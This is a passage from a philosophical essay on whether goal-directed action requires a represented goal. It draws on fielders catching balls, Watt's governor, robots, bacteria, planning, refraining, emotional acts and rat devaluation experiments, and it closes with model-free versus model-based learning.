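This rises at a steady rate, but not if she is standing anywhere else along the ball's path. The table gives tan *α* for a ball that travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and lands 60 metres from the batter after four seconds, taking *g* as 10.

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | What she should do |
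|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres from the batter | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Run back, because the rise is speeding up |
| 60 metres | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Stay, because the rise is steady |
| 70 metres | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Run forward, because the rise is slowing down |

A fielder who runs so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate will meet it without working out where it will land. Seville Chapman proposed this strategy in 1968, and *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their speed in this way. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, describe a related strategy for balls heading to one side, in which the fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. They argue that fielders cannot be predicting the landing place, because fielders usually run in curves, and someone who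 knew where the ball would land would run straight there.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on this argument. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) analysed how 11 people in virtual-reality headsets ran towards simulated balls that started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from the runner's starting point. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger. Changing gravity altered the runners' paths in a way that a model based on keeping the ball's image steady could not reproduce, even with extra adjustable values. A model that kept predicting where and when the ball would land matched the runners' paths much better, and also produced curved paths. Under normal gravity the two models make almost the same predictions, so earlier experiments could not easily distinguish them.

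The experiment was small, and the participants did not catch real balls. Aguado and López-Moliner also leave open whether the brain represents gravity or only responds to a combination of visual cues. Still, the experiment weakens the best-known example of a skill that works without prediction. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) also weaken it in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, where they find that people do not use Chapman's strategy to judge whether they can catch a ball.

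Even if fielders never predict the landing place, they may still represent a goal. Chapman's strategy explains how a fielder runs but not why she is running. If the umpire stops play, she stops too, although the ball is still in the air and its image is no steadier than before. The natural explanation is that she was trying to catch the ball and no longer has a reason to. Schlosser makes this point about skill in general in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*. People mostly use skills such as typing and driving for some further end, and they usually keep even a spontaneous walk or a whistled tune within the limits of their other plans.

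### Governors and robots

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder based an argument on the engineering problem of keeping a steam engine running at a constant speed. One way would be to measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to open the steam valve, adjust the valve and repeat. A device that worked like this would need to represent the desired speed.

James Watt's governor does the job without any of these steps. The engine turns a spindle, from which two arms hang on hinges, each with a heavy ball at its end. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve. If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns at a speed *ω*, they settle at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where

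cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω*²).

With arms half a metre long, *θ* is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute, 60 degrees at 60 turns and 69 degrees at 70. No part of the governor represents the desired speed. The engine's steady speed depends on its load, the steam pressure and how the arms connect to the valve.

Van Gelder thought that minds might work more like the governor than like the calculating device. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he proposes the testable hypothesis that thinking creatures are dynamical systems, whose parts continually affect one another in ways that equations can describe.

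William Bechtel objected, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed and the valve responds to the angle. Van Gelder had already argued that the angle and the speed affect each other too closely for one to stand for the other. Their dispute hardly matters to the question of goals, because Bechtel's argument concerns the engine's present speed, not the speed it is supposed to reach. The governor is good evidence that a system can regulate itself without representing a goal. But it could refute the claim that goal-directed action requires such a representation only if it were acting, and not just serving the purposes of the people who run the engine.

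Robots are harder to dismiss, since they move about and deal with obstacles. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built several with no central model of their surroundings, and described them in a 1991 paper with the same title as Dreyfus's. He built them in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected, the next made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensing directly to movement, and Brooks thought the robot's purposes were implicit in the layers, with no need for a list of goals. However, the third layer had to correct for the detours that the lowest layer caused, so it had to keep track of where the robot was supposed to be going, which looks rather like a stored goal.

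Wilson and Golonka describe simpler robots, built by Maris and te Boekhorst, that turned away from any obstacle they detected. The builders disabled the front sensor, so a robot that met a block head-on pushed it along until it detected something at its side and turned. Together, several robots gathered scattered blocks into heaps, although nothing in them had to do with heaps. Wilson and Golonka conclude that the robots were not really tidying. This is surely right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to do without represented goals, because it implies, as the marble in a bowl does, that a state must be more than a reliable result to be a goal.

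Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their view radical enactivism, try to explain, without appealing to representation, how a mind can be directed at something. They accept that the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but they deny that the rings have content, by which they mean something that could be accurate or inaccurate. In their view, the same is true of brain states, however reliably those states are connected with the world. They hold that simple minds are directed at things in their surroundings because of how their ancestors lived, and that only creatures with language and shared customs have thoughts with content.

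Hutto and Myin are right that a reliable connection is not enough for representation. But they also claim that it is a confusion to ascribe content to inner processes. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh argues that enactivists should settle for the weaker claim that psychologists need not do so. On the weaker claim, whether a fielder represents the place where the ball will land depends on which explanation best fits the evidence. Replacing content with ancestral history also raises a problem. Natural selection gives functions to hearts and kidneys too, so history alone does not distinguish an animal's goals from the functions of its organs.

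### Bacteria and other simple organisms

The American philosopher Tyler Burge proposed a way to make that distinction in a 2009 paper on primitive agency. A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. Burge counted its swimming as something it does, because the whole organism moves in a coordinated way and the movement serves its needs. Digestion also serves its needs, but it happens in only part of the organism. When a current carries the paramecium along, the whole organism moves, but not through its own coordinated effort.

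Burge held that a paramecium represents nothing. In his view, representation begins with perception, which involves telling how things are despite changes in how they affect the senses. For example, we see a person walking away as staying the same size, although her image in our eyes shrinks. A paramecium only reacts to what touches it. If Burge is right that paramecia act without representing anything, agency existed on Earth long before representation.

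Fermín Fulda reaches a similar conclusion about bacteria. He thinks that biologists have assumed, wrongly, that bacteria must be either mere mechanisms or simple minds. In his view they are agents without cognition, which respond to their surroundings as offering opportunities and dangers. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how little this may involve:

1. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second.
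2. It tumbles briefly and sets off in a random new direction.
3. Chemical changes in its receptors keep a trace of how much sugar there was a few seconds earlier.
4. If there is more sugar now than there was then, it puts off the next tumble.
5. It therefore spends more time swimming towards sugar than away from it.

The bacterium can detect whether things are improving but not where the sugar is most concentrated, like the searcher in the game of "hot" and "cold". Its receptors carry a trace of recent conditions, but nothing in it seems to represent a state it has yet to reach.

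Fulda's later paper *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets two conditions for a scientific account of agency. It must find a place for agency among natural causes and show that agency is indispensable to the explanation. An account of the bacterium as an agent clearly meets the first condition but less clearly meets the second, since the chemistry of the bacterium's receptors accounts for every tumble. Fulda can reply that the chemistry does not explain why such different movements all tend to bring the bacterium to food.

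Yet it is not obvious that food is the bacterium's goal. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients but are no use to them. As with the thermostat whose sensor reads too high, we can describe this in two ways. Either the bacterium is looking for food and has made a mistake, or it is looking for a certain kind of molecule and has found it. Natural selection favoured the swimming because it led to food, which is a reason to prefer the first description. But then getting food is the function of the swimming, and we have not found a goal in addition to that function.

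Burge's distinction between swimming and drifting is real and does not depend on representation. Anyone who counts behaviour as goal-directed action when a whole organism does it and it has a function should therefore reject the requirement that the goal be represented. A defender of the requirement can insist that a goal is more than this, and can point out that a person who finds a window stuck looks for another way to freshen the room, whereas a bacterium that cannot swim has no other way to reach sugar.

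### Problems that seem to need representation

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that opponents of representation had chosen easy examples. A fielder can see the ball, and Watt's governor is connected to its engine, so each can respond to the thing itself. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if this is impossible because the thing is absent, imaginary or abstract. Someone choosing a present for a friend who is abroad cannot respond to the friend's face. Valuable possessions share no look or feel that someone could use to sort them from worthless ones.

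Wilson and Golonka discuss the jumping spider *Portia*, which seems to face a problem of this kind. It sometimes stalks its prey by a long detour that takes the prey out of sight. Before setting off, it sways from side to side and scans the scene, as if planning a route. They argue that this scanning, together with the structure of its eyes, lets the spider find a way using only what it can see at the time. That may explain how it chooses a path, but it is less clear how it explains why the spider keeps going when it can't see the prey.

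Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin replied to Clark and Toribio that imagining something absent may consist in reliving an earlier perception. If seeing a friend's face involves no representation, then perhaps reliving the sight of it does not either. As Schlosser points out, it is hard to see how this would work, because the face is no longer there to respond to. Much thinking about the future also involves no imagery.

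Schlosser argues that planning would be representation-hungry even if Degenaar and Myin were right. Imagining a beach is something a person does at one moment, whereas a plan, like the one to spend Easter on Capri, has to last until she carries it out. He considers what his opponents could offer instead of a lasting representation:

- Opportunities that she perceives can explain what she does when she gets to the airport, but not why she went there.
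- Reliving her decision might set her off again, but people carry out plans without going over their reasons each time.
- Habit cannot explain a first holiday alone, even if every step of it is familiar.
- A disposition to do a certain thing in a certain situation could amount to a simple plan, such as inviting a friend to dinner on next seeing her. But someone who decides to go "somewhere with nice beaches" has not yet settled on anything to be disposed to do.
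- Skills that she learned from other people and now exercises in her head must exist in her either as dispositions or as representations, so they offer no further alternative.
- A stable pattern in a dynamical system would have to last through every change of scene and guide her choice of flights and hotels, and it would then be a representation under another name.

This is a strong argument that planning involves representation, though Schlosser accepts that someone may think of another explanation. It is less clear that planning is a separate kind of case, because his objection to dispositions depends on the plan being vague, which is close to Clark and Toribio's point about abstract things.

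Schlosser also argues from planning against people like Dreyfus, who accept that plans are representations but deny that skills involve any. He asks how a plan could start and constrain a skill that involves no representation. But someone can turn on an old-fashioned thermostat because she wants a warm room, and this does not make the thermostat represent anything. A plan might start a skilled movement in much the same way. It is harder to explain how a plan shapes the movement while it is under way, for example when a pianist plays more softly because a child is asleep next door.

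### What kind of representation

Several philosophers have proposed simpler kinds of representation, taking a position between the claim that all action involves a represented goal and the claim that skilled action involves none. In 1995 Ruth Millikan described representations that both describe a fact and direct action. For example, a hen's food call indicates to her chicks that there is food and summons them to it. The chicks can respond without combining a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan thought that such representations came first and that separate beliefs and desires developed from them.

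The gallery visitor fits this description well. Seeing a picture as too close means both registering how things stand and being ready to step back, and it does not involve a figure for the best distance. Dreyfus would recognise the experience, and Searle could say that it has conditions of success. But this description leaves out flexibility. If a wall behind the visitor stops her from stepping back, she needs to separate what she wants from what she usually does about it before she can think of asking for another room.

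Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks whether states that direct behaviour pass Ramsey's test, which requires them to work as representations and not merely as causes. This is fairly easy to answer for a hen's call, because the chicks make a mistake if there is no food. For a visitor's sense of being too close to a picture, one would have to show that it guides her by standing for something about the picture or her view of it, rather than merely causing her to step back.

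Schlosser describes a common theory of movement control on which the brain stores programs for movements and corrects them by comparing predicted with actual sensations. Practice builds up these programs, which is why a guitarist at first has to place each finger and later only has to intend a chord. Many researchers think the programs represent goals, although the guitarist is not aware of them.

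Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia argued in 2014 that these motor representations stand for outcomes, such as grasping a nut, as well as bodily movements. Part of the evidence comes from monkeys that learned to pick up food with two kinds of pliers. Ordinary pliers grip when the hand closes, while reversed pliers grip when it opens. Some cells in the brain area that prepares movement were active at the same stage of the grasp with both tools, although the hand movements were opposite. Their activity seems to be tied to getting hold of the food, whichever way the fingers move.

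If so, a tennis player may represent hitting the ball while knowing nothing about the angle of her racket, and Dreyfus was wrong to infer from her ignorance of the angle that she represents no goal. But these outcomes are small and immediate, and nobody has found a motor representation of winning a match. Butterfill and Sinigaglia also think that motor representations differ from intentions in form, somewhat as a map differs from a list of directions. They therefore have to explain how an intention to pick up a cup activates the right motor representation.

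An earlier paper, *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001), divides action differently. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether she might reach it in time or whether the driver might see her and wait. There are good reasons for her to run, but she is not aware of them as reasons. Butterfill contrasts this with action a person performs partly because she finds it reasonable. He thinks rats, dogs and infants act only in the unreflective way.

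Unreflective action still involves a represented goal. Butterfill says that an agent who acts this way cares about the outcome but may not be aware of why her action is a sensible way to get it. In his main example, a man buys lilies for a friend to cheer her up. Philosophers who explain the man's reasons by his beliefs and those who explain them by the function of his action can both accept that he intends to cheer her up. They disagree about what makes her liking lilies one of his reasons. So a dog can meet the requirement to represent a goal even if it cannot think about reasons.

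Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, which is mainly about AI systems, treats agency as a matter of degree. He calls a system outcome-directed if its behaviour shows that it tends to bring something about, and goal-directed if real inner representations are responsible for this. Systems can be more or less sophisticated in how they represent their goals and work out how to reach them. A bacterium may therefore be outcome-directed without being goal-directed, and a planner is more sophisticated than a creature that can only follow a gradient. Whether a system has such representations at all is still a yes-or-no question, but we learn less about the system from the answer than people on either side of the dispute have supposed.

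Shea considers how well an agent's goals fit together, which theories of represented goals usually leave out. His example is someone at a buffet who wants to eat as much as she can and also wants her friends to think well of her. She has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, or she will keep undoing with one action what she achieved with another. The same could happen to someone who wants a room to be both fresh and warm. If she opens the window whenever she notices the stale air and shuts it whenever she notices the cold, she may achieve neither goal, even though she represents both well.

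## Whether the goal must be something not yet real

A fresh room, a caught ball and the alchemist's gold do not exist while someone is working towards them, and most of the examples so far have been like this. The representational requirement leaves open whether the end state is real, but Sartre held that every act is directed at a non-actual state. His view adds the non-actuality claim, that the end state must not be real while the agent acts. Several everyday kinds of action count against this claim, and some may also count against the requirement.

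### Keeping things as they are

Suppose a woman leans on a door to hold it shut while a dog pushes from the other side. She is maintaining a state that already exists, as is someone who keeps a window open (one of von Wright's elementary acts) or treads water to keep her head above the surface.

Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, argues that behaviour done for a goal should normally stop once the agent registers that she has achieved it. The woman goes on pushing even though she can see that the door is shut, so her goal must be to keep the door shut, not simply to have it shut. She can never finish doing that while the dog is there. Wiegman mentions staying fit as another goal that people never fully realise.

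Standing guard is a stranger case, because a guard may never have to correct anything. If nobody comes near the vault all night, it would have been just as safe without him. He is still guarding it because he is ready to step in, like Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill. The only event in this example that hasn't happened is a burglary, which is not the guard's goal.

These cases refute the non-actuality claim, at least on its plainest reading. They do not refute the representational requirement, because people can represent what is already the case. The woman can have the shut door in mind as her goal, and this can guide her pushing.

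### Refraining

Someone has a mosquito bite and does not scratch it. If her goal is for the bite to stay unscratched, that state already exists. She may also want the bite to heal, which lies in the future, but she need not. Children, for example, sometimes leave an itch alone just to see whether they can.

A defender of the non-actuality claim could deny that refraining is an action. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are actions, and a person who is asleep or has not noticed the bite does not scratch it either. Unlike them, the concert-goer can leave the bite alone on purpose, for a reason and with some effort, and she can fail. If scratching is an action, it would be odd to deny that resisting the urge to scratch is one too.

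If a concert-goer's refraining from scratching is an action, it refutes the claim that a goal must be something not yet real, just as holding a door does. It is also fairly good evidence that goal-directed action requires representation. A sleeper may be just as still as the concert-goer, so the difference between them must be internal, and an obvious part of it is that she has scratching in mind as something not to do. She does represent something unreal, the scratching, but it is the opposite of her goal.

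### Activities with no finishing point

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished two kinds of process by whether we can say that we have done something while we are still doing it. When we are seeing something, we have already seen it, and the same is true of thinking and living well, which he called actualities. But when we are building a house, we have not yet built it, and when we are learning something, we have not yet learned it. He called these processes movements. Building also produces a house, whereas Aristotle thought that seeing produces nothing beyond the seeing itself.

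Aristotle regarded a movement as an incomplete action, if an action at all, and reserved "action" in the full sense for cases in which "the end is present". The claim that a goal must be something not yet real would therefore exclude what he considered the best examples of action. He still thought that such actions have an end, and Murphy, in *Aristotle's ΚΙΝΗΣΙΣ-ΕΝΕΡΓΕΙΑ Distinction and the Ends of Human Action*, reads him as assuming that every human action, whether a movement or an action in the full sense, is ordered towards one.

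In *The Midlife Crisis*, Kieran Setiya (2014) uses a similar distinction to explain why people who have achieved their ambitions can find their lives empty. He calls an activity telic if it aims at a point where it will be finished, as walking home does, and atelic if it does not, as with going for a stroll or spending time with friends. (Aristotle listed walking among the movements, but he may have meant walking from one place to another.) A person can stop a stroll but cannot complete one. If she turns back after ten minutes, she has still been for a stroll, whereas someone who turns back on the way home has not walked home.

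Setiya was answering Schopenhauer, who held that all willing comes from a lack. The same answer applies to Sartre's claim that people act only when they see their situation as lacking something. Telic activities do involve a lack, because it makes sense to pursue them only while they are incomplete. But Setiya writes of someone out for a stroll, "You are already there." Sartre could say that she lacked a stroll before she set out, which explains why she started walking but not why she is still walking.

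Thompson's account of unfinished action does not fit her well either, since her walking is not on its way to being a finished stroll. Setiya concedes that people can engage in atelic activities only by way of telic ones. To stroll, she has to put one foot in front of the other and step over obstacles, and with each step she aims to put her foot somewhere it is not yet. The non-actuality claim therefore holds for the steps but not for the stroll, though it was supposed to apply to the whole action.

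The stroller probably meets the representational requirement. She knows she is out for a stroll, and if she finds a path flooded, she takes another instead of going home. Humming is less clear, because people often hum without noticing. But someone who says "I didn't know I was" when a colleague complains was not humming intentionally by Anscombe's test, and there is little reason to think her humming had a goal.

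### Acts done from emotion

In "Arational Actions" (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse described things people do in the grip of an emotion and for no further purpose, such as kicking a door in anger, jumping for joy, gouging holes in a hated person's picture, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. She held that in most such cases the action is intentional, the agent would not have done it without the emotion, and the agent does not do it for a reason, because she does not believe it will achieve something she values.

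Hursthouse considered two hidden desires that might supply a reason, a desire to express the emotion and a desire for pleasure. In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) agree with her that people often do these things without either desire. But two other philosophers have proposed better candidates.

Michael Smith's account of actions that express emotion is the simplest. A grieving man rolls around in his dead wife's clothes because he wants to and believes he can do so by doing just what he is doing. His grief explains why he has this odd desire. Peter Goldie thought some of these desires needed more explanation. Jane's hatred of Joan makes intelligible a desire to scratch out Joan's own eyes, but Jane scratches out the eyes in a picture of her instead. On Goldie's account, Jane will not attack Joan, so she only wishes for it and imagines it. She therefore represents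 a non-actual state that she is not trying to bring about. Critics have pointed out that people can imagine such things and do nothing, and Goldie accepted that his account does not cover kicking a table.

Scarantino and Nielsen object to Smith that a man with a fetish for his wife's clothes could have the same desire and belief as the grieving man without feeling any grief, so the desire and belief cannot explain what makes the grieving man's action emotional. This seems right, but the representational requirement is not meant to explain what makes an action emotional. For that requirement, it matters only whether the grieving man has the desire, and nothing in the example suggests that he lacks it. Scarantino and Nielsen also describe a father who shoots a dog that has attacked his daughter and keeps shooting after it is plainly dead. If he had wanted only to kill the dog, he would have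 stopped, so the later shots must have some other goal or none.

Wiegman's complaint is that Smith can fit a new desire to every case, and has no independent way of saying which desires an angry person will have. He presses the point with experiments on displaced aggression:

1. Half the participants do hard anagrams to jarring music while an irritated voice keeps telling them to speak up. The others have easy anagrams, soft music and neutral interruptions.
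2. An assistant then reads out some questions. With half of each group she makes mistakes and politely reports a below-average score. With the rest she reads correctly and reports an average one.
3. Participants rate the assistant, believing that their ratings will affect her chances of a summer internship.
4. Only those who were both provoked at the start and given the poor score rate her badly.

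They cannot simply be punishing the assistant for her mistakes, because participants who had not been provoked heard the same mistakes and did not mark her down. If provoked people wanted to restore their status by belittling someone else, those with average scores should have marked her down too.

Wiegman's own explanation depends on his view that a goal is a single representation that determines both which behaviour the agent selects and when she has got what she wanted. Someone who wants a cold beer goes to the refrigerator because she thinks there is beer in it, and stops looking when she has one. In anger, he argues, different mechanisms can determine these two things. One registers that somebody is treating the angry person badly, and another gives her an urge to move against whoever seems to be in her way. She marks down the assistant, but it may take an apology from the experimenter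 to calm her. Since no single representation determines both, he concludes that she acts without a goal.

A critic could answer that moving against someone is itself the goal. In other experiments, angry participants have given people hot sauce to eat, electric shocks or blasts of noise. Wiegman admits that participants could hardly find so many ways to hurt people without expectations about what each would do. He compares these expectations to those that guide someone walking aimlessly, who places each step carefully but has no destination.

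The comparison is apt, but it supports the representational requirement more than it undermines it. As with the stroll, the agent represents a small-scale end, such as harming the assistant's chances. She does not represent the larger aim of changing how others treat her, but Wiegman calls that aim the evolved function of anger, not her goal. So if he is right, some actions have no represented goal because they have no goal. That would refute Smith and anyone else who holds that all action needs a represented end, but not the representational requirement, which concerns only action for an end.

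Kicking a door is similar. If the woman kicks it for no end, her kick is not goal-directed. If her end is just to kick it, she has that in mind when she swings her foot at the door and not at the wall, and the kick is not real until her foot lands. Some acts done from emotion take much longer. In *On Being Reactive*, Setiya describes drafting protest emails at work and having to be made to ask whether they will improve anything. Often they obviously will not, but he has the finished email to aim at, whether or not it serves a further purpose.

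Psychologists have not settled how much emotional behaviour is goal-directed. Agnes Moors explains emotional behaviour as ordinary goal-directed behaviour whose goals matter a great deal to the person. *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) disputes this view.

### Rewording the claim

Someone who thinks the non-actuality claim is partly right can try to reword it. The smallest change is to say that the end state is not *yet* actual, and to count the future of a present state as part of the end. At noon, then, the woman wants the door to be shut at one minute past. This fits her if she is holding on until a friend arrives with the key, but it fits the stroller badly, since she could stop now without falling short of anything. The rewording also makes the claim nearly empty, because all action takes time and so has some future.

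The requirement could instead be that the end state is not guaranteed to continue, which covers the door, the swimmer and the unscratched bite. But if somebody has quietly bolted the door from the other side, it will stay shut whatever the woman does, and she is still trying to keep it shut. Her trying depends on her taking the shut door to be at risk, whether or not it is.

At most, the end state has to seem possible to the agent. It does not have to be possible. Some people tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this cannot be done, but those who had tried it certainly had an end. If "merely possible" means possible but not actual, the end state does not have to be that either, since the shut door is again a counterexample.

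Each of these failures suggests that the requirement should concern how the agent regards the end state, not the state itself. The best wording is therefore that she represents the end state as something to be brought about or kept. This covers the fresh room, the shut door, the stroll and the squared circle. It amounts to the representational requirement with an intention's direction of fit, and it applies whether or not the end state is real.

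### What the door-holder has to know

Even so, keeping a state involves something non-actual. Imagine two women leaning on the same door with the same force. One is resting her back, and the other is holding the door shut against the dog. Both know that it is shut, and both may be glad of it, but only the second leans on it because it would open if she stopped. Treating a state as something to keep means treating it as something that could otherwise be lost. So the second woman seems to need some grasp of von Wright's comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

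The woman need not be thinking about an open door, just as a swimmer can tread water while chatting to a friend, with no thought of sinking. But she seems to need more than a disposition to push harder when the door gives and to ease off when it does not, because a spring has that too. A thermostat keeps a room warm in much the same way. Wiegman denies that a thermostat has the information that turning on the heating will warm the room. That assumption is just built into its structure, and the same is true of the spring.

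The woman's behaviour depends on more than the pressure she feels. If someone calls out that the dog is back on its lead, she stops pushing before anything about the door has changed, whereas a spring would keep pushing. Similarly, the swimmer puts her feet down when her friend mentions that the water is only waist-deep.

The news might reach the woman as a shout, as barking from the far end of the garden or as the sound of a bolt. These have in common only what they imply would happen to the door if she let go. The best explanation of her response is that she has this information and uses it, consciously or not, rather than just having a further disposition to respond to such news. An animal that responds only to the push itself may also keep something as it is, but there is less reason to call this a goal and not just the function of its response.

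## Experiments that separate habits from goal-directed acts

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used experiments to separate goal-directed acts from habits. They change what a rat's act leads to, or how much the rat wants the result, and see whether it goes on acting as before. A habit, in this sense, is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth.

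### Testing for belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions for counting an animal's behaviour as goal-directed:

- The behaviour depends on the animal's knowledge that the act causes the outcome (the belief criterion).
- The behaviour depends on the animal's present desire for that outcome (the desire criterion).

This is close to Davidson's pairing of a pro attitude with a belief, but experimenters can now test for each half. They test for the belief by changing whether the act brings the outcome, and for the desire by changing whether the animal wants that outcome.

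An animal that corrects its course, as a cat does when a bird hops away, looks purposeful but does not necessarily meet the belief criterion. Chicks correct their path as they run towards a bowl of food. Wayne Hershberger made the bowl retreat when they ran at it and approach when they walked away. The chicks kept running at it, though this got them to the food only about 30 per cent of the time.

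Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that 30 per cent might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson replied in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) by describing an experiment with a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. When the pecking died out, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed pecking produced food, it should have learned to hold back from the trials in which it held back and got food. Instead, each run of those trials started the pecking again, which suggests that the pairing of signal and food caused it.

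### Making the food unwanted

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the best-known test of the desire criterion in 1981. It is called outcome devaluation, and it works as follows:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, some of the rats eat pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several rounds they eat fewer pellets. Control rats get the pellets and the injections at separate times and do not learn to avoid the pellets.
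3. All the rats go back to the lever, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenters count the presses.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the controls.

Withholding the pellets in the last step is essential. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something nasty, and even a purely habitual animal would have slowed down. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and got a nauseating pellet, so the rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad.

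In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested whether illness simply puts rats off the lever or the whole box. They trained rats to perform two acts for two different foods, then made one food unpleasant. The rats cut back on the act that had produced that food but kept up the other, whereas general queasiness would have reduced both.

The test can still make a goal-directed act look like a habit. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that when rats had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry and were then made thirsty instead, their behaviour changed only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. The other rats had not yet learned what it was worth to them when thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that their behaviour was not goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson gave this example themselves, and they regard their criteria as practical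 guides rather than as tests that settle a case at once.

Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson adapted the method for children between one and four years old in 2008. The children touched pictures on a screen to see different cartoon clips. The experimenters then showed one clip repeatedly until it lost its appeal, and tested the children without showing any clips. Children over about two touched the picture for the repeated clip less than the other picture, while the youngest did not distinguish between them. This is fairly good evidence that the older children were acting for particular clips, but much weaker evidence that the youngest were not acting for a goal, since they may have lost track of which picture went with which clip or hoped for any clip at all.

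### Making the act pointless

The belief criterion calls for a different change, in which the outcome stays attractive but no longer depends on the act. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. The usual measure of how far an outcome *O* depends on an act *A* is

Δ*P* = *P*(*O* given *A*) − *P*(*O* given no *A*).

If a press produces food six times in ten and food never comes otherwise, Δ*P* is 0.6. The experimenter then starts giving free food when the rat does not press. Once food is just as likely without a press as with one, Δ*P* is 0. Food still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely.

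Hammond showed in 1980 that rats pressing a lever for water press less once water becomes just as likely when they don't press. The free water could explain this, since it leaves the rats less thirsty and gives them something else to do. Dickinson and Mulatero therefore used two acts in 1989, each with its own reward. When one of the rewards also came free, the rats mainly gave up the act that produced it. They seem to have been sensitive to what each act brought about.

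This is von Wright's comparison between what happens if the agent acts and what happens if the agent doesn't. A rat can be sensitive to the difference without thinking about it. It may only have kept count of what followed pressing and what followed doing something else.

### How practice can remove sensitivity

In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the pellets. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats with 100 but not in the rats with 500, which kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. By the desire criterion, the additional training had turned lever pressing from a goal-directed act into a habit.

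Dickinson later argued that practice produces habits indirectly, by making the rate of pressing steady. A beginner's rate varies, so it learns that pressing more brings more food. A practiced rat presses at a steady rate and no longer has this experience. The explanation predicts that habits should also form early when pressing faster brings little extra food. Suppose that a rat gets a pellet for every ten presses. At 20 presses a minute it gets two pellets, and at 40 it gets four. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, the rat gets about one pellet a minute at either rate. Rats trained in the second way do become insensitive to devaluation sooner. Rats that have a choice between two responses during training stay goal-directed even after a great deal of practice, which also supports Dickinson's explanation.

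### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Computer scientists who study learning from rewards distinguish two ways of choosing that resemble habit and goal-directed action. A model-free learner stores a value for each act in each situation and picks the act with the highest value. A model-based learner predicts where each act would lead and calculates the value of that outcome.

A model-free learner corrects a stored value after each act by a fraction of the following error:

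*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the act, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value stored for doing *a* in *s*. *R* is the reward that follows the act. The next situation is *s*′, the act the learner chooses there is *a*′, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value stored for doing *a*′ in *s*′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The middle term lets value spread backwards from one act to the one before. If pressing the lever has a value of 10 and γ is 0.9, then walking up to the lever, which brings no reward itself, comes to have a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

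Suppose a pellet has been worth 10, so the stored value of pressing the lever is 10, and then illness makes a pellet worth minus 5. The model-free learner has not pressed the lever since it fell ill, so it has had no chance to correct the stored value. That value is still 10, so it presses when it returns to the lever. The model-based learner predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, looks up what a pellet is worth now, and gets minus 5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it does not press.

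The same numbers show why the test must be run without food. Let the learner correct its value by a tenth of the error, and ignore anything that happens after each press:

| | Error after one press | New stored value |
|---|---|---|
| No pellet, pellets devalued | 0 − 10 = −10 | 9 |
| No pellet, pellets still good | 0 − 10 = −10 | 9 |
| Pellet arrives, pellets devalued | −5 − 10 = −15 | 8.5 |
| Pellet arrives, pellets still good | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 |

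When it receives no pellets, a model-free learner slows down at the same rate whether or not it has come to dislike them. When it does receive pellets, it slows down only if it dislikes them, so an observer could mistake it for a planner.

The stored 10 is also a kind of forecast, since it stands for future reward and can be wrong, but it does not specify what the reward will be. It resembles the expectation in Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifier, reduced to a single number. It has the direction of fit of a belief, because the learner changes the number when it fails to match what happens. A model-free learner can therefore represent something that is not yet the case without representing the goal of its act.

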